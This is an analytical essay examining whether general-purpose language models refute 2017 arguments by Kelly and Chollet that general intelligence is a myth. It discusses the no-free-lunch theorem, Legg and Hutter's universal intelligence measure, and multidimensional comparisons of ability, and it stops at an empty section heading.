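# Whether general-purpose language models refute the claim that general intelligence is a myth

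## The claim and the machines set against it

General intelligence, in the loosest sense, is the ability to handle many different kinds of mental task. Psychologists use the phrase for something that people have in differing amounts, while AI researchers use it for the goal of building a machine as versatile as a person, which they call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In the late 2010s several technology writers argued that the phrase describes nothing real, in people or in machines. They were disputing the idea of superintelligence, an AI that outdoes humans at practically everything. A few years later companies began to sell language models, programs that can draft a contract and debug software in the same conversation, and some commentators now think these systems have settled the matter.

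### Two essays from 2017

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, published one version of the argument in that magazine on 25 April 2017, as *The AI Cargo Cult*. The full text is also on Kelly's blog, The Technium, as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. Kelly set five counter-claims against the assumptions he saw behind the fear of an AI takeover:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.
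2. Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not have them either. Human intelligence evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, and Kelly places it in a corner of the space of possible minds.
3. Cost will limit the copying of human thought into other materials. In theory any computer can run any computation, but only with unlimited memory and time. Kelly therefore expects that a machine with very human-like thinking would need something like living tissue.
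4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite. Kelly knew of no physical quantity that is, and asked why the ceiling should lie far above us.
5. Intelligence is only one ingredient of progress. Curing a disease takes experiments, and cells do not grow faster because the scientist is clever.

The points about cost, ceilings and experiments are reasons to expect a superhuman AI to be expensive, limited or slow. The points about dimensions and general-purpose minds, which are the ones at issue here, imply that there is no such thing to build. Kelly also used them to predict hundreds of new kinds of artificial mind, "none that will be general purpose". He added that he could be wrong, and that the chance of a superhuman AI was above zero.

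The New Atlantis argued in an approving post that it is a mistake to credit humans with general-purpose intelligence, and therefore a mistake to expect it of AI. This inference is shaky because engineers are not limited to building what evolution happened to need, so a specialised species could in principle make an unspecialised machine. Kelly also made a separate argument from engineering trade-offs, which does not depend on human nature.

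François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, criticized a narrower idea, the intelligence explosion, in an essay he dates to 27 November 2017, "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". In such an explosion, an AI slightly better than people at solving problems in general would design a better AI, which would design a better one still, and human ability would soon be far behind. Chollet answered that general intelligence does not exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had long warned of such an explosion, quoted much of the essay in its rebuttal, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

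Chollet based part of his case on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. He also observed that an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human, and doubted that a newborn human brain would last more than a few days in an octopus's body. Finally, he argued that intelligence depends on surroundings as well as the brain, since children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence. He concluded that nobody can make a mind arbitrarily intelligent by tuning its brain alone, just as a factory cannot raise its output by speeding up one conveyor belt. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *François Chollet*, he described intelligence as emerging between a brain, a body and an environment. He allowed that human intelligence has "some degree of generality", but insisted that it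 remains specialised in the problems of human life.

Both essays use the claim against forecasts of superintelligence. Such forecasts assume a quantity that people have some of, that a machine could have more of, and that helps with nearly every task, including designing the next machine. If general intelligence is a myth, there is no such quantity. One program may beat us at Go and another at reading X-rays, but neither would be "smarter than us", so the forecasts would be confused rather than merely premature.

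MIRI thought the theorem proved much less than this, and illustrated the point with coins. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular biased coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. Given enough flips, this rule will learn the bias of any coin. A person does better still, because they can notice that HTTHTTHTT repeats. Averaged over every possible sequence, most of which have no pattern at all, none of the three beats a 50–50 guess. But the real world is full of patterns, so it is natural to call the person more general than Laplace's rule, and Laplace's rule more general than the fixed guess. This seems right, and it means the theorem loses most of its force as an argument about real machines. MIRI's argument does not show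 that anyone could build a machine with much generality, and nobody had done so by 2017.

### What AI could do at the time

Chollet correctly called the AI of the day "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks". The celebrated system that autumn was AlphaGo Zero, from the AI company DeepMind. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explained how it learned the board game Go without studying human games. A neural network that began with random play proposed moves and estimated who would win, and a search procedure used those estimates to choose better moves. The program played itself in this way, and the network used the results to improve its predictions. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its only input was the position of black and white stones, so nobody could even ask it a different kind of question.

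Seven weeks later the same company showed that the method worked for other games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied one algorithm, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training and the leading shogi program after less than two. But the team trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network). As *Learning to Play* (2026) puts it, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The method was general, at least across three board games, but each trained network was specialised for one. Sceptics could point to these narrow players, while MIRI pointed to the method and asked why something similar should not one day learn to reason.

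Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, sided with the sceptics. He told Scientific American, for *AI versus AI*, that it would be a mistake to think the Go result had taught us anything about general intelligence, and that the approach would fail in messier areas such as language and robotics. Programs were in fact doing badly at language. One from Etzioni's own institute scored about 42% on science questions for 13- and 14-year-olds, according to Axios' *AI can beat humans only one game at a time*. The AI Index, a yearly survey of the field from Stanford, warned that a machine's performance could collapse after a slight change to its task. BloombergQuint's *Artificial Intelligence Still Isn't a Game Changer* (2017) quoted its example of a person who reads Chinese characters, who probably also understands spoken Chinese, knows something of the culture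 and can recommend a dish, none of which could be expected of a character-recognition program. Kelly's forecast of many narrow AIs and no general one was therefore a fair extrapolation from every system that existed at the time.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The network consists of layers of simple connected units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections. Developers collect a large body of writing and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that did follow. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives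 4.6. The program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

The task is broader than it sounds, because people write about everything. The next line of a proof, a court judgment and a computer program each depend on different things, and one set of weights has to predict them all. In *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, a later essay on The Technium, Kelly suggests that the models pick up reasoning because human writing has reasoning in its structure: a scientific paper is an argument, and so is a thread of angry comments. The explanation is plausible, but he offered it after the fact, and he notes that no theory of intelligence had predicted the result.

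After this stage, a network continues text, which isn't always helpful. Given a question, it may well produce four more, as if it were continuing an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further by reward. The model writes several answers, which are scored by human raters, by a second model that imitates the raters, or by an automatic check that a sum is right or a program runs. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning, the family of methods that produced AlphaGo Zero, but here it starts from a network already trained on human text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, finds that recent gains have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Much of that extra computation is spent writing out intermediate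 steps before the answer.

To use a language model, a person types a prompt containing instructions, a question, and perhaps some documents or worked examples. The model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and predicts again. Its weights stay fixed throughout, so a lawyer and a chemist who consult the same model use the same weights, and only the text they give it differs. People call language models general-purpose mostly because a new task requires a new prompt rather than a new training run, which AlphaZero needed for each game.

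Fixed weights also have a drawback. Kelly complained in *Three Modes of Cognition*, a February 2026 post on The Technium, that a model forgets a correction by the next conversation, while a human employee learns on the job. Developers partly work around this with a harness, the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The model itself only produces text. If someone asks it to repair a faulty program, it writes a request, in an agreed format, to run the program's tests. The harness runs them and adds the results to the prompt. The model then reads the results and proposes a change, and the process repeats until the tests pass. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, works this way. The harness can also save a file of notes and add it to later prompts, which gives the system a kind of memory without changing the weights.

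Tool use slightly complicates the argument about generality. In 2017, Kelly expected engineers to combine narrow kinds of thinking into "societies of mind". A language model that uses a calculator for arithmetic and Stockfish for chess resembles such a society, and is a weaker counterexample to the claim than a model that does both by itself.

### What a benchmark score is

Most of the evidence about these systems comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The score is usually the percentage of tasks done correctly. The 42% on school science was a benchmark score.

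Such scores need careful interpretation. If every question on a test has four options, blind guessing earns 25%, so a score of 42% covers only 17 of the 75 points between guessing and perfection. Scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed and on the harness, the software around the model, which may let it run code. If the questions and answers were in the training text, the model may have memorised them. A system that averages 50% might be mediocre at every task, or excellent at half of them and very poor at the rest. Even a score without these problems may be misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work.

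### The question, and why a quick answer fails

The basic question is whether one machine's ability to do many unrelated kinds of mental work shows that the critics were wrong to call general intelligence a myth.

The writer Robin Sloan, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted in January, thinks language models are plainly general. Unlike earlier landmark systems such as AlphaGo, which each had one purpose, language models turned out to have a vast number. This is a strong answer to Kelly's forecast. Kelly now describes the leading models as "by default, generalists" in *Most Improbable Agent of You*, a post on The Technium from autumn 2026, although he still expects the future to belong to a swarm of different AIs.

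But the critics asserted more than the forecast. No product can overturn a theorem about all possible problems, and a long list of abilities does not show that they come from a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and denies that it is one unified capacity. If that is right, a machine can have general intelligence even if Kelly is correct that intelligence has no single scale.

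A quick "no" is also inadequate. Developers train the models to predict words, but that leaves open what the models can do afterwards. The models still fail at things a child can do, but people have gaps in their abilities too, as Chollet insisted when he called human intelligence specialised. No machine could refute a claim that counts any gap in ability as proof of specialisation. In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and his website now lists "general intelligence", meaning the capacity for autonomous abstraction, as a main research interest. Whether language models have refuted the 2017 claim depends on which of these things "general intelligence" means.

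## Four things the claim can mean, and what would refute each

The claim that general intelligence is a myth can be a mathematical claim, a point about measurement, a finding about people or a prediction about technology. The critics of 2017 switched freely between these meanings, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

*No universal mind* is the claim that no mind can be good at every possible problem. Chollet relied on it when he cited the "no free lunch" theorem. Its precise form is a theorem, so no observation can count against it, not even a perfect score on every existing benchmark. A critic would have to find a mistake in the proof or show that the theorem is irrelevant to the question at hand.

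*No single scale* is the claim that intelligence has many dimensions and that one number cannot measure it. Kelly argued on The Technium that if there were only one dimension, we could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and that nobody has evidence for such a ranking. Part of this is a matter of definition, since anyone can average a set of scores and choose whether to call the result "intelligence". The rest can be tested. Kelly would be right if scores on different tests were unrelated, but it would count against him if a system's average on ten tests predicted its score on a quite different eleventh.

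*No general human mind* is the claim that human intelligence is a set of specialised abilities. Because the claim is about people, the evidence has to come from people, and no language model can settle it. Kelly's *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015) suggests that we call our intelligence general-purpose because it can solve more kinds of problem than the other minds we have met. That seems a fairly good reason to call it general, at least by comparison. Human success in settings that evolution never prepared us for also counts against the claim. MIRI's examples are driving cars, flying aeroplanes and walking on the Moon. Useful tasks that people cannot learn, however long they train, count in its favour.

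*No general machine* is the forecast that AI will remain a collection of specialised systems. One sufficiently capable counterexample would refute it. Kelly allowed that engineers could make a "Swiss-army knife" mind that does many things passably and none of them very well, so a chatbot with middling skill at everything is compatible with his essay. A chatbot that matches specialists in many fields would contradict the essay, but it might not refute his stronger prediction that "no one entity will do all we do better", since it could still be worse than people at something.

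A separate complaint is about the term AGI. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that executives and investors use this vague term to attract money, avoid accountability and influence policy. It cites a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the definition of AGI to $100 billion in profit. All of this could be true whatever machines can do, so it is not evidence for or against any of the four claims.

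### The argument for refutation

The case that language models have refuted the critics runs roughly as follows:

1. The critics said that no machine would be general.
2. One language model performs well across many domains.
3. Performing well across many domains is general intelligence.
4. So the critics were wrong.

The conclusion follows only if "general" has the same meaning in the critics' claim as in the third premise. This is plausible for Kelly, given his forecast. It is less plausible for Chollet, who thought human intelligence was specialised despite everything humans can do, so a similar range in a machine would give him no reason to call its intelligence general.

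Experiments can test whether one model performs well across many domains. The evidence in favour comes from benchmarks that cover many subjects. The evidence against includes uneven ability, brittleness (failure on a task that differs only slightly from ones the system solves) and the lag in physical skill. Each of these limits how well we can say the model performs, or in how many domains.

The third premise is a definition, so no experiment alone can establish it. If general intelligence means breadth, the range of tasks a system can already do at a given level, the premise is true by stipulation. If it means efficiency in learning new skills, we also need to know how well models pick up an unfamiliar task from a prompt. If it means one underlying capacity, the relevant evidence is whether scores on different tests rise and fall together, and whether training in one domain improves performance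 in others.

Some people who build these systems don't accept the premise either. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, according to the AI news site The Decoder, but he thinks they still can't learn from experience. At a meeting in Davos that Fortune (2026) covered in January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade and did not expect it to come from models built exactly like the current ones. Both take general intelligence seriously as a goal, but neither treated breadth alone as enough.

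### The no-free-lunch theorem

The theorem that Chollet cited comes in several versions. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the best-known one, which concerns search. A problem *f* assigns a cost to each of a finite number of candidate solutions. A search procedure *a* examines the candidates one at a time without repeating any, and may use the costs it has already found to choose the next candidate. Let *d* be the list of costs it has found after *m* steps. Then for any two procedures a₁ and a₂,

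Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum runs over every possible problem *f*. In words, if all problems are equally likely, the two procedures have the same chance of producing any given list of results. Any measure of success that depends only on this list must therefore have the same average for both, even if one of them is a clever algorithm and the other picks candidates at random.

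A small case with three inputs, A, B and C, shows why. A problem assigns each input a yes (Y) or a no (N), so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible problems. The aim is to find a yes in as few checks as possible. One procedure checks the inputs in the order A, B, C, and the other in the order A, C, B.

| Answers at A, B, C | Checks needed in order A, B, C | Checks needed in order A, C, B |
|---|---|---|
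| N N N | never finds one | never finds one |
| N N Y | 3 | 2 |
| N Y N | 2 | 3 |
| N Y Y | 2 | 2 |
| Y N N | 1 | 1 |
| Y N Y | 1 | 1 |
| Y Y N | 1 | 1 |
| Y Y Y | 1 | 1 |

Every order of checking the inputs finds a yes within two checks in six of the eight problems. No procedure can do better, because whatever the earlier answers were, an unchecked input is a yes in exactly half of the problems consistent with them.

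Learning from examples has the same limit. Suppose a program sees the answers at A and B and must guess the answer at C. For every pair of answers at A and B, one problem has a yes at C and one has a no, so every rule for guessing is right in four of the eight possible problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that Wolpert showed in 1996 that every learner answering yes/no questions averages 50% accuracy on cases it has not seen, taken over all possible problems.

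Now suppose the world never produces NYN or YNY, where the answer flips and then flips back. Of the six remaining problems, the order A, C, B finds a yes within two checks in five, and the order A, B, C in only four. The theorem still holds for the full set of eight, since A, B, C makes up the difference on the two missing problems. Wolpert and Macready's general point is that a procedure that does well on one class of problems does correspondingly worse over the rest, but this doesn't matter if the rest never come up.

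In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe a sharpened theorem under which all procedures tie on a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling the answers of any problem in the set always gives a problem in the set. The six problems fail this test because shuffling NNY can give NYN, which is not one of them. Igel and Toussaint report that the problem classes people meet in practice are unlikely to pass it.

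### Why structure in the world matters

Wolpert and Macready did not think that real problems are spread evenly over all possible ones. But they warned that the existence of structure alone gives no reason to prefer one procedure to another, because the procedure has to match the structure. In the example, someone who knew that two problems were missing, but not which two, would have no grounds for choosing between the orders.

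Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, illustrates this with two scientists who have the same collection of learning methods. Both test the methods on data held back from training, but the first then uses the method that did best and the second uses the one that did worst. Averaged over all problems, the two scientists do equally well. Everyone would still prefer the first scientist's approach, and Wolpert argues that this preference depends on an assumption about the world that no one has managed to write down.

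A better argument for the critics than Chollet's is that perhaps every domain has its own structure, so a system suited to one is bound to be unsuited to the next. Goldblum and colleagues tested something close to this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A short program can produce data with a pattern, but almost all random data need a program about as long as the data themselves. The chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by even 21 bits, less than three letters of text, is at most about one in a million.

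Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks could greatly compress the labels in many real datasets, which would be all but impossible if the labels were random. They also rearranged tables of data about airline delays and online clicks into images, and networks designed for pictures learned from them even though the tables had no spatial layout. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave much higher probability to number sequences with simple rules behind them, and even language models with random, untrained weights also gave these sequences higher probability. So different domains seem to share at least one kind of structure, simplicity, and a single type of network can exploit it in all of them. This weakens the idea that each domain must have its own kind of learner, though it doesn't show that one trained model will be good at everything.

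Wolpert objects that arguments of this kind assume a particular distribution of problems and then derive the advantage from that assumption. He is right that nobody can prove the next dataset will be compressible, just as nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past. But philosophers have discussed this problem since David Hume, and it applies to a chess program or a human scientist as much as to a general-purpose system. It therefore gives no special support to the view that intelligence must be narrow.

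### Legg and Hutter's definition

Ten years before the essays of 2017, two researchers had defined a kind of intelligence that covers every computable problem without counting them all equally. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an agent that acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards. Their simplest example is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one. A more capable player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

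Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 as much. The weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

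The formula gives sensible results for simple cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, earns high reward in one fairly complex environment and very little elsewhere, so its score is very low. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would score higher, because it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would score. They described the human brain as quite specialised, since much of it processes input from the senses, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might outscore it.

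Some critics had already objected that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that it does not apply because they never gave all environments equal weight. They allowed that someone might prove a different theorem limiting every agent a computer can run, but knew of none. The forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the existing theorems uninteresting, since we only need a system that does well in most environments, but raises a similar possibility, that generalising might turn out to be very hard for some deeper reason. If anyone could make that reason precise, it would be a serious argument for the critics.

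No program can calculate the K in this definition exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The formula also yields a single number by construction, so it cannot show that different abilities correlate. It does show that "more general" can have a precise meaning even though no agent is good at everything.

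### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, revived the old dispute by saying on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that humans are highly specialised and their apparent generality is "simply an illusion". His example was chess, which people play poorly compared with computers because they cannot hold enough possible lines of play in memory. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* recounts.

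Hassabis conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he defended generality by arguing that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer), and so could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also pointed out that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

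The theoretical defence is weak. With unlimited memory and time, a home computer from the 1980s could run any learning program too, so by this standard nearly every computer is general. Kelly made much the same complaint in 2017. The historical defence is much better because it concerns what people have done with finite brains. LeCun's chess example shows only that people are bad at one thing. It would refute the generality of human intelligence only if "general" meant "good at everything", which is the confusion Hassabis accused him of.

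### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

LeCun and three co-authors answered two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing the two terms and claim that humans are neither universal nor general. They argue that even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are finite, and it can represent only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible functions. In their view, we feel general because we cannot see our own blind spots.

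The arithmetic is correct. A 10 by 10 grid of black or white squares can form 2^100 different pictures, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A rule that sorts them into "yes" and "no" must cover every picture, so writing out a rule with no pattern takes about 10^30 bits, far more than all the world's computers can store. The share of these rules that fits in a brain is practically zero.

But the share that fits in any machine is also virtually zero. The measure gives practically the same result for an octopus, a person and every computer anyone could build, so we cannot use it to determine which of them is specialised. Almost all the rules left out are also patternless, and no one could state them, let alone want a machine to learn them. Counting every rule equally repeats the assumption that makes the no-free-lunch theorem true and largely irrelevant. If we gave more weight to simple rules, as Legg and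 Hutter do, the human share might be large or small, but nobody has measured it.

The paper's better evidence concerns useful problems that people really are bad at. Goldfeder and colleagues observe that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is weak compared with a computer, and that programming a computer to beat him is no longer particularly difficult. This shows a blind spot, but it also shows people getting around it, since they write the programs. Whether that counts as human generality depends on whether we let people use tools.

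Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They reject rival definitions as infeasible, inconsistent or impossible to assess. They consider Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system can do well in every computable environment, and definitions based on human abilities inconsistent because humans are not general.

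I think the proposal concedes more than Goldfeder and colleagues intend. They count tasks outside human reach only if those tasks have "utility", which they leave undefined, in order to exclude an infinity of useless ones. That restriction is reasonable, but it means the infinitesimal fraction no longer matters for their definition, and it should not matter for anyone else's. A machine that could learn any human task better than a human would also be what many people mean by AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, which is fair. Still, the word "general" has never required covering every possibility; a general store, for example, does not stock every possible object.

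*No universal mind* is therefore true, and language models don't refute it. But it is also true of people, every computer and the adaptable machine that LeCun and his co-authors hope for, so it was never a reason to expect AI to stay narrow.

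## Whether many dimensions of ability rule out a general-purpose machine

Kelly's first objection to superintelligence was that intelligence has no single scale, and he thought this was enough to make "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. His argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence consists of many abilities, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and memory, and each comes in degrees.
2. Different minds combine these abilities in different proportions.
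3. So no mind is smarter than another overall, and "smarter than humans" means nothing.

To illustrate the second step, Kelly writes on The Technium that a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns but is dim in other ways. A calculator is similarly uneven in its abilities. He compares minds to symphonies, which differ in pitch, melody and tempo as well as loudness, and complains that forecasters draw intelligence as if it had only one dimension, like loudness.

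The first two steps are hard to dispute. Even someone who thinks one number summarises human intelligence well can accept that people have separate abilities, since the number might work only because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. The third step is doubtful because it doesn't follow from the first two.

### Three systems and three abilities

Suppose that three systems take tests of mathematics, writing and planning, each marked out of 10.

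| System | Mathematics | Writing | Planning | Average | Average with planning counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 3 | 6.67 | 5.75 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.33 | 6.50 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8.67 | 8.50 |

A has a higher unweighted average than B because it leads by a total of five points on mathematics and writing, while B leads by four on planning. B comes out ahead if planning counts for more than 1.25 times as much as each of the others. The scores don't determine how much planning should count, so Kelly is right about this pair.

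He is wrong about C, which ties with A in mathematics and beats both systems on everything else, so it comes first under any positive weights. Economists say that one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Dominance doesn't require a common unit. If the mathematics examiner switched to marks out of 100, the averages would change, but C would still be at least as good as the others on every test. Dominance requires only that each test can rank the systems, which Kelly grants when he calls each ability a continuum.

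"Better all round" therefore has a clear meaning even without a single scale of ability. Kelly relies on that meaning himself when he predicts that no entity will do everything we do better than we do it.

Many ordinary words work the same way. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss "healthier", which depends on the heart, the muscles, freedom from disease and so on. They imagine Bill, who has great muscles and bones but a mediocre heart, and a long row of possible Suzys. Every Suzy has somewhat worse muscles and bones than Bill, and each has a slightly better heart than the one before. The first Suzy also has a worse heart than Bill, so she is clearly less healthy. The last has a far better heart, so she is healthier than Bill, but no particular Suzy marks the change. D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that such comparisons are often vague because several ways of combining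 the dimensions are acceptable. A vague word still has clear cases, so on this account "smarter" would be vague between A and B and clear for C.

Dominance is a demanding standard. If abilities were unrelated, the chance that a given one of two randomly chosen systems beat the other on every test would halve with each extra test, from one in eight for three tests to about one in a thousand for ten. A critic could also keep adding tests until the human won one, such as recalling what that person had for breakfast. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* popularised the term, avoids this problem by requiring superiority only in "virtually all domains of interest". Someone must then judge which abilities are of interest, but that is much easier than deciding how much each one counts.

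### Baseball and supersized machines

The computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a 2017 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He pointed out that all five of Kelly's counter-claims could be true and superintelligence could still exist, because a machine could outperform us without thinking like us or improving without limit. Felten took no position on whether human intelligence has one dimension, and thought the question open for machines. But he rejected the idea that many dimensions make comparison meaningless. He gave the example of a centre fielder in baseball, who has to run, throw, hit accurately and hit with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at each of these, and so is far better at the job.

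A reader objected in the comments that we know the component skills of centre field and can measure them, but understand intelligence much less well. This is a fair point about evidence, because without a complete list of mental abilities, nobody could be certain that a machine had surpassed us on all of them. But the claim that it had would still be meaningful, and we can often compare abilities without a complete list, as when we judge that a typical adult is more capable than a toddler.

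Felten also expected that, if machine intelligence stayed multidimensional, machines would surpass humans on more and more abilities, with a long period in which each was better at some things. This describes language models better than the idea that AI becomes "human-level" on a single date.

Ben Garfinkel and others parodied this style of argument in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), an April Fool's joke that gives seven reasons why no machine could be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" is a meaningless idea. The parody came out more than three weeks before Kelly's essay appeared in *Wired*, so they were targeting a familiar kind of argument rather than Kelly in particular.

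The joke works because size has several dimensions. If one person is taller and another is heavier, we may not know which to call larger, but a cargo ship is larger than both. The argument about size has the same form as the one about intelligence, and it leads from true premises to an absurd conclusion. That form is therefore invalid, and the argument about intelligence needs a further premise.

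However, the analogy is a poor reason to expect superhuman AI. Size has only a few dimensions, which everyone can name and measure, and they tend to increase together. If one object is twice as tall as another of the same shape, it has eight times the volume. There is no agreed list of mental abilities, and improving one may not improve another. Large machines were also common in 2017, while no AI at the time outperformed people at more than a few things.

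Kelly's own comparison, with physical powers, is closer. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. This is a reason to doubt that anyone will soon build a system that dominates us mentally. But it describes only what engineers have built, and they built specialized machines partly because few customers wanted a single machine for very different tasks. It doesn't suggest that comparing a machine with a person across many abilities is meaningless, since Kelly has to make that comparison to report the result.

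### What forecasts of superintelligence lose

If intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, that weakens some forecasts of superintelligence more than others, depending on how the forecaster defines the word. In the classic definition, which the statistician I. J. Good gave in 1965 and Chalmers (2010) quotes in *The Singularity*, it is a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition covers every intellectual activity, so it needs no overall score. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the parody, similarly describes AGI in Big Think's *Superintelligence* as a machine better than us at all goals.

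Chalmers's definition of superintelligence is more vulnerable to Kelly's objection. He describes superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This requires measuring the distances between minds as well as ranking them, which takes something close to the scale that Kelly denies. Chalmers acknowledges that his argument assumes a measure of intelligence that applies to any system, and that someone might question this assumption. Graphs of exponentially growing intelligence have the same weakness, because their vertical axis needs such a scale.

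Good's intelligence explosion is less vulnerable because it mainly requires machines to get better at one activity, designing machines. A critic can still doubt that progress in design would continue, or that it would improve other abilities. Those are substantive doubts about how AI development works, but they have little to do with whether "smarter" has a meaning.

### The general-purpose computer

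Computers are a second example of how something can vary along many dimensions and still be general-purpose. Speed, memory, storage and power consumption are separate qualities, so whether a phone is better than a desktop computer depends on what the buyer wants. Both are still general-purpose because either can run a vast range of programs.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used this case in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022). Pinker, a psychologist, had compared "superintelligence" to "superpower". He wrote that anyone can imagine a being with flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, but no single physiology provides all of these, and real flying machines and X-ray machines each use their own technology. Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations.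 The sceptic might reasonably ask why one "superpower" should enable such different things.

Pinker replied that even a single skill such as driving had proved very hard to automate, and that the successes so far had come from engineering aimed at that problem. Aaronson thought Pinker's point would have been good advice for computer designers starting a century of work, but a bad argument for calling the device they were working towards incoherent.

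Aaronson is right that the idea of a general-purpose machine is coherent, but the analogy to computers doesn't address much of Pinker's practical worry. A computer is general because people write a separate program for each job, and the hard part of automating driving is writing the program. Language models are a more direct answer to Pinker, since one set of weights does many jobs that used to need separate software.

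Kelly argues from engineering trade-offs that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, so a do-everything mind will lose to specialised ones. This is often true of computer chips. A chip designed only to decode video uses less power for that task than a general-purpose processor. But a machine can lose to specialists and still beat people. Suppose that three specialists each score 10 on one of the tests above and 1 on the other two. C now loses to a specialist on every test, but it still dominates B, and if B's scores are those of a person, then C is superhuman on every test.

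The trade-off would protect us only if human minds were close to the best compromise that physics allows. Aaronson gives reasons to doubt this. The width of the birth canal and the body's limited energy supply restricted brain size, and there was no evolutionary pressure to optimise the brain for algebraic number theory.

### Separating generality from capability

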